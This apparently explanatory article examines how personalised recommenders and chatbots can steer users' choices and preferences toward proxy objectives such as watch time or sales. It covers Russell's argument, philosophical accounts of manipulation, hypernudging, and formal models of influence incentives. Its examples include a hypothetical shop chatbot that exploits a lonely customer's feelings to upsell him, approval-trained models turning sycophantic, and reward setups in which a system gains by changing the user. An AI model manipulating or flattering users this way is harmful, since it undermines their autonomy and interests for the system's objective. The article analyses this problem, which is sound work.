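# How AI systems that use personal data can steer people's choices toward the systems' own objectives

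## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Personalisation means changing what a system shows or says according to data about the individual user. Video feeds, online shops, social networks and chatbots that store earlier conversations all do it. Companies usually set these systems to increase a measure such as minutes watched, approving ratings or sales. Researchers in several fields have asked whether such a system will shift people's choices, and in time their wants, toward whatever increases that measure and away from what they would choose on reflection.

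### How a personalised system works

Suppose someone has decided to be asleep by eleven. At half past ten she opens a video app, meaning to watch for ten minutes. The app uses a recommender system, which is software that chooses and ranks the items a person sees. Its operator has set it to maximise watch time.

The app records which videos she finished, which she swiped away and at what hour. The software uses that record to build a user model, a stored or learned representation of one person used to predict what she will do or like. A user model need not look like a description of a person. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in an interview for the World Economic Forum that to the algorithm "each person is simply a click history", meaning the last hundred or thousand items and whether the person clicked.

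The software then estimates how long she would watch each candidate video and puts the highest estimates first. On YouTube, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a recommended video that the viewer ignores counts as zero, and one that she abandons after a minute counts as one minute. Whatever she does becomes feedback, which is added to her own record and, along with everyone else's, to the data the company uses to retrain the system. At ten past twelve she is still watching. By the app's measure, the evening has gone well, because the calculation did not include her eleven o'clock limit.

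Other feeds count several actions at once. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* describes the code that the social network X released in 2026, in which a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) reads a user's history of likes, replies and shares. It estimates the probability of each action the user might take on a post, and the post's score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a} w_a \, P(a \mid \text{user's history, post})$$

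The operator picks the weights used to score posts in a feed. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like is worth 1 and a reply 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3. One with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.45, so it goes higher in the feed even though it is less likely to get a like.

A chatbot differs mainly in the last step, where it writes a reply instead of ranking items. Its user model may be a file of remembered facts or only the conversation so far, and its feedback may be a thumbs-up. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that too much optimisation for approval can make a model deceptive or sycophantic (telling users what they would like to hear).

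### Proxies and horizons

Watch time and thumbs-up ratings are proxy objectives, simple measurable quantities that a system pursues in place of the person's real interests. A company may also care about larger goals, such as whether its customers are happy. But according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, software can't use those goals to choose which post to show one person at one moment, because nobody has a good way to connect such a small decision to its long-term effect. Engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent, is available immediately for every post. The choice of proxy matters. For example, YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, then switched to watch time after clickbait thumbnails spread widely.

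Watch time is also a flawed measure. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, explains that a long watch may reflect enjoyment or passive consumption, and a short one may reflect dislike, quick satisfaction or a search for something else. The paper's ranking model for YouTube Shorts also learns from likes, dislikes and survey-style feedback, so at least one very large service does not rely on watch time alone.

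*Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of 1,445 sessions on social media apps, found a correlation of only 0.20 between regret and session length, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Regret correlated more strongly, at 0.48, with the mismatch people perceived between the time they had intended to spend and the time they spent. An operator who knows only how long the late-night viewer watched therefore knows rather little about whether she will be sorry. Some of the stronger correlation may arise because people who feel bad about a session may be readier to judge that it ran longer than they intended. Regulators have also considered the time of day. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission complains, among other things, that TikTok's assessment of its own risks disregarded the time minors spend on the app at night.

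A system's choices depend on how far ahead it looks as well as on what it counts as reward. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which the system tries actions and those that raise a numerical reward become more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) gives the example of a neural network that learned Atari games from scratch this way. This training produces a policy, a rule that uses the history so far to pick the next action. The policy's horizon is the number of steps whose reward it takes into account. A myopic system maximises only the expected value of the present reward, $r_t$, while a system with horizon $H$ maximises the expected value of $r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+H-1}$. A myopic video feed picks the video the user will probably watch longest now. A feed with a horizon of a month picks the video that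 leads to the most watching over the month, which may be one that alters the user's tastes.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports that recommenders have traditionally optimized for the short term, but that training them for long-term engagement is a growing trend. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a method for raising long-term retention that Pinterest engineers tested on 24 million users and then deployed. Retention is not bad in itself, since people also return to services that are good for them.

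### Russell's argument and a doubt about it

Russell gave the worry its best-known form in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that a feed designed to maximise clicks has a better solution than showing people what they already like, which is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". The system gets more clicks when it predicts people's choices correctly, and some people are easier to predict than others. Russell's example is people with extreme political views. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) adds that a more emotional user may also be easier to predict. If the items people see also change them, the system can gain clicks by first making a person more predictable and then showing them what they are now likely to click.

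The book counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. That is a strong claim to base on a mechanism whose real extent had "yet to be measured", as Carroll and colleagues (Russell among them) wrote three years later. Russell was more guarded in the World Economic Forum interview. He said that the companies hold the data that could settle the question, and that outsiders' analyses are suggestive but not conclusive. He also qualified his statement that algorithms have learned to manipulate people with the phrase "according to the mathematical models that we built".

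*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post that quotes the passage from the book, accepts the principle but doubts that it describes present systems. The reasoning is that changing a person is hard, so any gain in predictability would be lost in the noise beside the much larger gain from showing things the person already wants to click. The discussion under the post produced a useful test, which is whether training would still favour extreme political content if it did not make anyone more predictable. The person who proposed it guesses that training would, because such content gets clicks immediately.

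If that guess is right, a feed could still radicalise people, but not through Russell's mechanism, and shortening the system's horizon would do little to prevent it. The doubt is reasonable for the feeds of 2019 but weaker for systems with longer horizons and better models of their users.

### Four claims in one

The worry joins four claims, and each of them could be true while the others are false.

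1. Prediction: personal data yields a useful model of the person.
2. Objective: the system pursues something simple that stands in for the person's interests.
3. Influence: pursuing it changes what the person chooses or wants.
4. Endorsement: the person would not endorse the change on reflection.

A feed might predict almost perfectly what the late-night viewer will watch without influencing her at all, because she would have found the same videos by herself. It might also change her a great deal by giving her a taste for cello music, and she might be delighted with the change.

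The cello case shows why a ban on all influence would be too broad. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that users often consent to having their preferences changed, and that a recommender should therefore learn which changes they accept. Quanta Magazine quotes Russell defining meta-preferences as "preferences about what kinds of preference-change processes might be acceptable or unacceptable".

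Endorsement is also the hardest of the four to measure. Revealed preferences are what a person's behaviour suggests she wants, in this case another video. Stated preferences are what she says she wants when asked, in this case sleep. The two can differ on a large scale. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets an engagement-based algorithm selected for them. A quick survey answer is less than a considered judgment, but it is usually the best evidence available. Whether an unwelcome influence is also manipulation depends on which of several competing definitions is used.

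### Three ways to lose an objective, and who chose the new one

A system's objective can displace a person's own without changing what she wants. When autoplay (which starts the next video by itself) gets her to watch one more, it steers a single choice, and the next morning she may want early nights as much as ever. A preference shift is a change in what she wants. After a year of short clips, she may no longer care about early nights, or may find films too slow. New information makes such a shift harder to test for, because someone who discovers a channel and then watches all of it may have wanted that kind of thing all along.

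The third way is delegation. She asks an assistant to plan her evenings and stops checking the plan. The assistant hasn't changed her mind, but wherever its objective differs from hers, the plan now follows the assistant's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that people may hand work to AI systems because it is convenient, which makes this loss of control hard to prevent without removing the convenience. Evidence on this loss is limited because independent researchers have little access to real conversations and few studies follow users over time.

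It also matters whether the operator intended the steering. An operator can ask for it, as when a shop instructs its chatbot to push a sponsored product. A system can also start steering people without being instructed to. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a shopping recommender that maximises sales and, without anyone intending it, shifts customers' preferences in ways that harm them. Russell thinks social media polarisation is a by-product of this sort, but adds that once an algorithm earns billions, its owners have every reason not to change it.

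An objective contains an influence incentive if the system can score higher by changing the user than by serving her as she is. Ordinary engagement measures do not discourage such changes. Carroll and colleagues note that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, as long as the user stayed engaged. Systems can also influence users without this incentive. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) examines algorithms whose designers assumed that preferences never change, and treats their effects on users as unintended.

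The distinction affects how to interpret experiments. If researchers tell a chatbot to sell something and it succeeds, they have shown that it can steer people on request, but not that chatbots in ordinary use do so unprompted.

### What each kind of study can test

| Kind of study | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual analysis | What would count as manipulation, or as a change the person endorses | How often either happens |
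| Mathematical theory | Whether an objective rewards influence | Whether real systems find and use the opportunity |
| Simulation | Whether training finds such a strategy with artificial users | Whether real people respond as the artificial ones do |
| Prediction study | How much personal data reveals about a person | Whether anyone can use the prediction to change that person |
| Laboratory experiment | Whether a system can shift a choice, and by how much | Whether the effect lasts, and whether it occurs unasked |
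| Field experiment | Effects on choices in daily life and, with follow-up, on preferences | Which part of the system caused them |
| Audit of a live system | What the system shows to which accounts | What the material does to the people who see it |
| Conversation logs and incidents | That something has happened in real use | How common it is, and what would have happened otherwise |

Studies of influence mostly report their results as percentage points or relative changes. Percentage points are the difference between two percentages. If 20% of shoppers pick a sponsored item without a chatbot's help and 30% pick it with that help, the effect is 10 percentage points. An advertiser could truthfully call the same effect a 50% increase, which is the relative change. Companies often report relative changes. For example, Chang and colleagues raised YouTube Shorts' main measure of viewer enjoyment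 by 2.67% in a 14-day test, so a score of 50 would have become about 51.3.

When an outcome is a rating rather than a yes or no, researchers often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. *Before You Scroll Again* reports average regret of 3.80 after YouTube sessions (standard deviation 1.87) and 1.70 after LinkedIn sessions (standard deviation 1.64). The difference of 2.10 is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The difference between YouTube and TikTok, which averaged 3.61, is about 0.1 standard deviations. Neither figure is the effect of an app, since people open different apps in different moods and for different reasons. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.4 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 66th percentile, and an effect of 0.03 would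 move her to the 51st.

An effect of 0.03 is negligible for one person on one evening. But Russell argues in the World Economic Forum interview that a feed nudges people hundreds of times a day, and that so many nudges can change them substantially. This is true only if the effects add up, and they may instead fade overnight or cancel out. Finding out which happens requires a study that measures the same people repeatedly.

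## Conceptual analysis: when influence on a choice becomes manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves only one acceptable option. They disagree about which influences in between are manipulative. An experimenter who wants to count a chatbot's manipulative messages has to decide this first.

A hypothetical online shop has a chatbot that remembers its customers. One customer, who recently moved to a new city, writes to it most evenings. The chatbot has inferred from his messages that he is lonely, and has learned from other customers' purchases that lonely people spend more after a friendly chat. When he asks about a £30 radio, the chatbot asks about his day, talks with him for 15 minutes and then recommends a £200 speaker. Everything it writes about the speaker is true, and he buys it.

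### Three accounts of one sale

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in their decision-making. The sale fits this definition because the software targeted the man's loneliness, and he doesn't know that its estimate of his loneliness triggered the friendliness. He may also have lost money, but Susser and colleagues consider the deeper harm to be to his autonomy, his capacity to make his own decisions.

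Now suppose the shop first shows him a notice explaining that his messages suggest he is lonely, that friendly chats raise sales and that the shop earns more on the speaker. He understands all this and buys the speaker anyway. The influence is no longer hidden, so it isn't manipulation on the hidden-influence account.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden. One of his counterexamples is an expert in targeted advertising who starts to see baby products online as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Klenk also argues that the hidden-influence account makes too much depend on the target. On that account, a salesman has not manipulated a customer who happens to see through his trick, even though he did just what he would have done to a customer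 who noticed nothing.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defends the link between manipulation and secrecy. It argues that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This works poorly for the man who has read the notice. He may wish the chat influenced him less, but he can close the app whenever he likes, so nobody is coercing him.

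The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes several rival accounts, including Robert Noggle's, which depends on the target's state of mind. In 1996 Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. For instance, a belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. If the man comes to feel that the chatbot is fond of him and that buying the radio would hurt it, his feeling does not suit the situation, and the chat was manipulative. If he just enjoys talking and likes the speaker, the chat was not manipulative, no matter how little he knows about the software.

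Nagging and peer pressure are difficult cases for this account because they can work without producing a false belief or a misplaced feeling. In 2025 Noggle widened it to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgment. That would cover the man if he reads the notice, thinks he shouldn't buy the speaker, and buys it anyway. Noggle's original version is also hard to apply to software, because its standard is the influencer's own ideals and it is unclear what a chatbot's ideals would be. Under that standard, a salesman who sincerely believes a falsehood does not manipulate anyone by repeating it. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which is easier to apply to a machine.

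Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. It has two conditions:

1. The influencer aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method.
2. The influencer disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so.

Both versions of the sale meet these conditions, because the shop would have used the friendly chat whether or not it taught the man anything about speakers. Software trained only to raise sales easily meets the second condition, since its objective doesn't reward showing a customer his reasons. But the definition is very broad. Klenk accepts that it covers parents who steer small children, and suspects that such manipulation is often permissible, so calling the shop manipulative in this sense isn't yet a criticism.

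In a third version, the designers have rewarded the software for giving customers relevant and accurate reasons. It infers that the man is lonely, does not mention the inference, and suggests a weekly cookery class near his flat where the same ten people meet each time. The definitions now give different answers:

| Version | Hidden influence | Induced mistake | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|
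| Friendly chat, inference kept from him | Manipulation | Only if he forms a false belief or misplaced feeling, or acts against his better judgment | Manipulation |
| Friendly chat after a notice he understands | Not manipulation | Only under the same conditions | Manipulation |
| Cookery class with accurate reasons, inference kept from him | Manipulation, if using his loneliness in secret counts as exploiting it | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

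Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will fit every case. Anne Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests identifying the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable. This approach seems better for AI systems, because the secrecy, the false impression and the indifference may each need a different remedy.

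### Process harm and outcome harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses a working definition of manipulation close to the ordinary meaning: deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. It distinguishes process harm, which lies in the attempt itself because it does not respect the person's own deliberation, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt changes a belief or an action in a way that is bad for the person.

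If the man sees through the chat and closes the app, he has suffered at most a process harm. If he buys the speaker with money he needed for rent, he suffers an outcome harm too. The process can be questionable even when the result is good. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donation, where making registration the default greatly increases the number of donors, largely through inertia.

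*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) describes two moral objections to manipulation. The Kantian objection is that it insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. The welfarist objection is that it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who probably know less about their lives. Personal data somewhat weakens the welfarist objection. A shop with three years of a man's messages may predict his purchases better than he can, but to choose well for him it would still need to know which purchases are good for him.

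Testers can look for manipulative tactics before a company releases a system, but they can observe outcomes only by studying people. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure both tactics and outcomes. European law, however, defines prohibited manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, as a later section explains.

### Four features, and the trouble with intent

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not settle on one definition.

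Incentive here means much the same as the influence incentive described earlier. If lonely customers buy more, a chatbot rewarded for sales has an incentive to keep the man lonely, perhaps by filling evenings he might have spent meeting people. The chatbot may never act on this incentive, because it has too little data or because training produced another strategy. Manipulative behavior doesn't require the incentive either, since an untrained system could do something manipulative by chance.

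Intent is meant to separate accidents from systematic behaviour. Under the paper's definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective. Henry Ashton, who co-wrote the paper, has proposed a test modelled on criminal law. The system must have alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action will cause the result, and benefit from it. The shop's chatbot easily meets most of these conditions. It could have just answered the question about the radio, it receives data on purchases, and purchases raise its reward.

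The hard part is establishing foresight, because a neural network does not contain a readable list of its predictions. The friendly chat might come from something like a forecast that friendliness leads to a sale, or from a habit copied from human sales talk in the training data, and the words on the screen would be the same. The network may also use different concepts from people, so even a researcher examining its internal workings might not recognize a plan to exploit loneliness.

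An alternative is to test behaviour. Carroll and colleagues point to work that defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Researchers could simulate customers who are put off by friendliness and see whether the chatbot finds another way to make the sale. If its friendliness were just a copied habit, it would probably stay friendly. But a system that adapts only after much retraining may have changed only because it was rewarded for something else, so a positive result would be clearer evidence that the system responds to consequences than that it foresees them.

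If the definition drops intent altogether, it counts a single covert and harmful message as manipulation even when the system sent it while trying actions partly at random during training. Another approach is to look for the intent in people. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing it from the aims of the designers, the product or the user, or else asking whether the effect was foreseeable, as in negligence law. This is probably the most workable approach for a court, which can ask what the shop knew about lonely customers without deciding what, if anything, a neural network foresaw. It works less well as systems come to act in ways their designers could not have predicted.

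Covertness and harm, the other two features, are also hard to measure. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether a chatbot influenced them in a particular way can prompt them to agree that it did, and the system's designers may not know its strategy. Measuring harm requires comparing how the person fared with how they would have fared otherwise.

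### Hypernudging

A nudge is a feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes their behaviour without removing options or changing economic incentives. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level nudges every customer in the same way. In *'Hypernudge'*, the legal scholar Yeung (2016) named the practice of using data to adjust the setting continuously to each person. *Hypernudge* describes software that finds correlations nobody would otherwise notice and uses them to shape the information around a decision, steering attention and choices where the designer prefers.

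In the shop, this could start with a message at nine o'clock that the man ignores. He replies to one sent at half past ten on a Sunday, so the next one also comes late on a Sunday and mentions what he talked about last time. Each response changes the next attempt. To do the same, a cafeteria would have to rearrange its shelves for each customer, and again after each visit.

When a shop personalizes its settings, customers see different versions and have little to compare, whereas outsiders can photograph a cafeteria shelf and argue about it. Carroll and colleagues report a legal scholar's worry that courts could no longer ask how a reasonable person would respond to an advertisement if it was aimed at one individual at one moment of the day. Even the company may be unable to monitor all the versions it produces.

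Hypernudging is not always manipulative. It could, for example, remind someone to take medicine at the hour when he usually remembers. According to Klenk, it becomes manipulation when the influencer chooses settings only for their effect, and software that learns only from people's responses does this by default.

### What a person wants to want

The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that people's behaviour does not show what they want, because the same act can come from very different states of mind. If he is right, a system that adjusts to people's behaviour may not serve them well. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies both ideas to recommender systems.

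Brown imagines scrolling past one video and stopping for twelve seconds at the next. He lists six explanations:

- He likes such videos and wants more of them.
- It caught his eye, but he has no preference between the two kinds.
- It caught his eye, but he thinks such videos a waste of time and would rather see the first kind.
- He thinks both kinds a waste of time and wants something else.
- He wasn't watching, because his spouse was talking to him.
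- He watched it because he hated it.

A system that records only the twelve seconds will treat all six alike and probably show him more of the same. Brown concludes that current recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design.

The argument is sound for a single signal such as watch time, but not for all behaviour. Over hundreds of videos, a spouse's interruptions would mostly average out, but shame and enjoyment would not, because a person can feel either one every night. Yet some actions express second-order desires. Brown himself cites an experiment in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time, without being paid to, and kept them until the final weeks. A recommender could learn from such limits, and from surveys, if its operator chose to give them weight.

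Brown also thinks that recommendations can help people understand themselves. He cites a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting lesbian storylines and playlists. But people can misread a feed. In a case he invents, a progressive Muslim woman sees posts aimed at conservative Muslims, decides that she must be behaving like a conservative, and sees less of her family in response. She may have been shown the posts only because of which part of London she lives in. Feeds can evidently change second-order desires (what a person wants to want) as well as first-order ones, so a standard based on second-order desires is also open to the system's influence.

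### The objection that all influence changes preferences

Friends, teachers and advertisements change what people want too. People's preferences have already been shaped by others before they open a video app, so there are no untouched preferences for the app to preserve or a regulator to restore. Some systems are also meant to change people. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises. Such software would be useless if it did not change what pupils believe.

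There is also no obvious substitute for the untouched preference. Comparing a user with the person she would have become without the recommender requires deciding whether the alternative is a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Each would have produced a somewhat different person, and some of them might have been more polarised than the real user. The section on simulations describes formal baselines that researchers have built for acceptable change, but choosing one still requires judging which changes are acceptable.

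According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation does not undermine its targets' autonomy, because they still make their own choices. She also argues that much manipulation is benign. Her main example is courtship.

The objection succeeds against the view that every large change in preference is a harm, and it makes outcome harm difficult to establish. It is much weaker against the accounts of manipulation, because they concern how an influence works and none of them requires a preference free of earlier influence. A music teacher who changes a pupil's taste by explaining what to listen for is not careless about the pupil's reasons. A cigarette advertisement that associates smoking with vigour creates a misleading impression, whatever its viewers wanted before.

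To judge which preference shifts are acceptable, a service can ask people beforehand which preferences they want to have, and ask afterwards whether they approve of the change. Approval afterwards is weak evidence if the system also shaped the standards by which the person judges. For example, someone who has lost the patience for films may be content with short clips. Asking beforehand avoids this problem but relies on the judgment of someone who has not yet experienced the alternative. She might refuse cello music that she would have come to love. The service may also have a financial interest in ignoring people's answers.

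Transparency allows people to resist an influence or consent to it, but it is unclear how much they would need to know. Carroll and colleagues ask whether people most need to know that a system is operating, how it makes decisions or how its developers trained it, and find no answer that holds in every context. Knowing about an influence also does not always weaken it, as with the man who reads the notice and still buys the speaker.

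A change might also be easier to accept if the person can undo it. The man can return the speaker within thirty days and delete his chat history, but he can't recover the evenings he spent with the chatbot. If he has come to prefer the chatbot to company, he may not want to undo anything. Irreversibility is a poor sign of manipulation, because learning to read is irreversible too. It is better treated as a reason for more caution before the change happens.

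The last reply depends on the influencer's aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man on a crowded underground train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out through the closing doors. Passengers on such a train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that does not excuse him. Similarly, a shop cannot defend exploiting loneliness by pointing out that every shop influences its customers.

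However, aims alone do not determine whether influence is manipulative, since a well-meaning friend can manipulate and an honest shopkeeper also wants to make a profit. It is doubtful whether a trained system has aims in the relevant sense, so the analysis has to consider the people who built it. They may never have intended to exploit anyone, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much care they owed their customers.

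## Mathematical theory: why a simple objective can reward changing the user

It is hard to establish whether a trained system has aims, but theorists can more easily work out what its objective rewards, because the objective is a formula they can apply to a hypothetical person with known responses. They have found two ways a simple objective can work against such a person. The system may do better on its objective by changing what she wants, or her wants may stay the same while the operator mistakes her impulses for them.

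### A decision process in which the person can change

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a system that acts step by step. Each action earns a reward and determines how likely each next state of the world is. One fixed reward function scores every step, and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change along with the person. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

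$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of states of the outside world.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the system.
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability of each next world state and next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world.
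- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score that the person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to a step.

The subscript on $R$ matters because people have opinions about what should happen to them when they are in another state of mind. A sober man may want his friends to take his car keys when he is drunk, but then object when they do it. With the subscript, the model can represent both judgments of the same act.

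With a single reward function, the best policy is the one that earns the most reward, but when there are several, a different policy may be best under each. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which of those reward functions should count when comparing policies.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

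In the paper's main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it later does nothing, he goes back to his original views. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows:

| | System does nothing | System pushes conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

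Suppose Bob scores each action according to the views he holds when the system takes it. The original Bob scores the first push at −100. By the second push he has changed, so he scores that one and every later one at 100. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, constant pushing earns

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

which is positive once $H$ exceeds 2. Leaving him alone earns $10H$. With two steps, pushing earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. With three steps pushing is already ahead, by 100 to 30, and with ten steps the totals are 800 and 100.

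The original Bob would score those ten pushes at −1,000, and in general at $-100H$. The system's total is high only because Bob gives most of the scores after the system has changed him.

### Why trained recommenders pursue this objective

Carroll and colleagues call the quantity in this calculation real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

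The subscript on $R$ changes from term to term because it is $\theta_t$, the person's cognitive state at step $t$. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning is usually rewarded for engagement, such as clicks. Each click reflects the user's state at that moment, including any changes the feed has already caused. A month's total therefore combines clicks made in slightly different cognitive states. This objective follows from how the company records the data, so no engineer has to choose it.

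Training treats changes in the user like any other consequence of an action. If a recommended documentary gives a user a taste for a subject and she then watches forty more, the policy gets credit for all forty. It would get the same credit if the first video had made her more anxious and the next forty had added to her anxiety.

Real recommenders match the formula only approximately. The match assumes that the user's history reveals her cognitive state fairly well, that people in the same state change in the same way, and that a click is a judgment of value.

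One defence of real-time reward, that the system was right to convert Bob if he really is that much happier afterwards, assumes that different versions of Bob score on the same scale and report their scores honestly. If the original Bob knew how the system would use his scores, he could object more strongly as the horizon grew, until converting him no longer increased the system's reward. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and this escalation has no natural stopping point.

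In another of the paper's examples, the influence is harder to defend. A person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. In both states she would rather the system did nothing. Yet ten steps of inaction score a total of 50, while nine steps of influence followed by one of inaction score 185. Influence produces the higher total because it raises the scores she gives, even to things she would rather do without.

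### Lock-in and the writer's curse

An obvious remedy is to score every step by the values the person had at the start, replacing $R_{\theta_t}$ with $R_{\theta_0}$. Converting Bob then brings only penalties, so the system does not convert him.

But suppose Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his values. The best policy is then to push conspiracy theories at every step. If he lost interest in them, the system would push him back, because only his recorded values count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In their more realistic example, a therapy chatbot learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, then keeps encouraging that thinking even if he would otherwise have come to question it. Recording his values again every year would not necessarily help, because the system may have kept them from changing.

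A system that maximises a user's initial values may still change them. The paper illustrates this with the writer's curse, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but an AI assistant could motivate him to, and he will hate it if he becomes a poet. An assistant that maximises his initial values makes him a poet and keeps him at it, even though he no longer wants to be one and every step scores −10 under his new values.

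### What a longer or shorter horizon does

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states she will pass through, compared with a system that never acts. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences her. This definition includes changes that are only side effects of pursuing something else.

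Their main theorem concerns a deterministic model of a person with two possible cognitive states who cannot return to the original one after changing. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then every policy that maximises real-time reward over a sufficiently long horizon changes the person.

Changing a user can increase the system's total reward because the system loses points once and gains more at every later step. Converting Bob loses 200 points but then earns 90 more per step than leaving him alone, so the system comes out ahead by the third step. Even if the gain were only 0.1 points per step, it would make up the loss after about 2,000 steps.

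These conditions are mathematically weak, but they include the factual premise that the changed person is worth more to the system. The theorem does not show that this is true of anyone. It may also require a longer horizon than any company uses.

Shortening the horizon removes some incentives to change the user. If changing a user takes 50 steps, a system that looks ten steps ahead can't learn to do it, and one that looks 60 steps ahead may not have time to make up for the reward it lost along the way. But a short horizon can also create an incentive. A misleading headline may get a click today and leave the reader disillusioned with everything the feed recommends afterwards. A short-horizon feed picks the headline because it doesn't account for the later loss of trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a horizon long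 enough to discourage clickbait might also reward the system for building a compulsive habit.

Influencing the user can also earn more than inaction only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's constructions, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less in each step after that. Its total is higher than inaction's only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. An engineer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive to influence the user and might wrongly conclude that there was none in between.

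It can be hard to tell how far ahead a feed optimizes. Suppose a feed always shows the video that it predicts will lead to the most watch time over the whole session. The feed appears myopic because it does no planning, but its prediction includes everything the user watches after that video, and the feed picks those later videos too. Each time the company retrains the predictor on sessions that the feed produced, the feed gets better at starting sequences that keep people watching. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session. YouTube was predicting session watch time in 2016. In practice, predictions are noisy, users change for other reasons and companies filter the results. The paper leaves open how much these factors weaken the effect.

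### Eight objectives and how each one fails

Even if no horizon is safe, a better objective might be. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the table lists the best policy under each for Bob and Derek.

| Objective | Whose values score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Converted | Left alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converted | Made a poet until the last step |
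| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Left alone, unless he starts out converted | Made a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step without the system | Left alone | Made a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system may not alter how the person changes | Left alone | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, with a horizon of one | Left alone, unless already converted | Made a poet |
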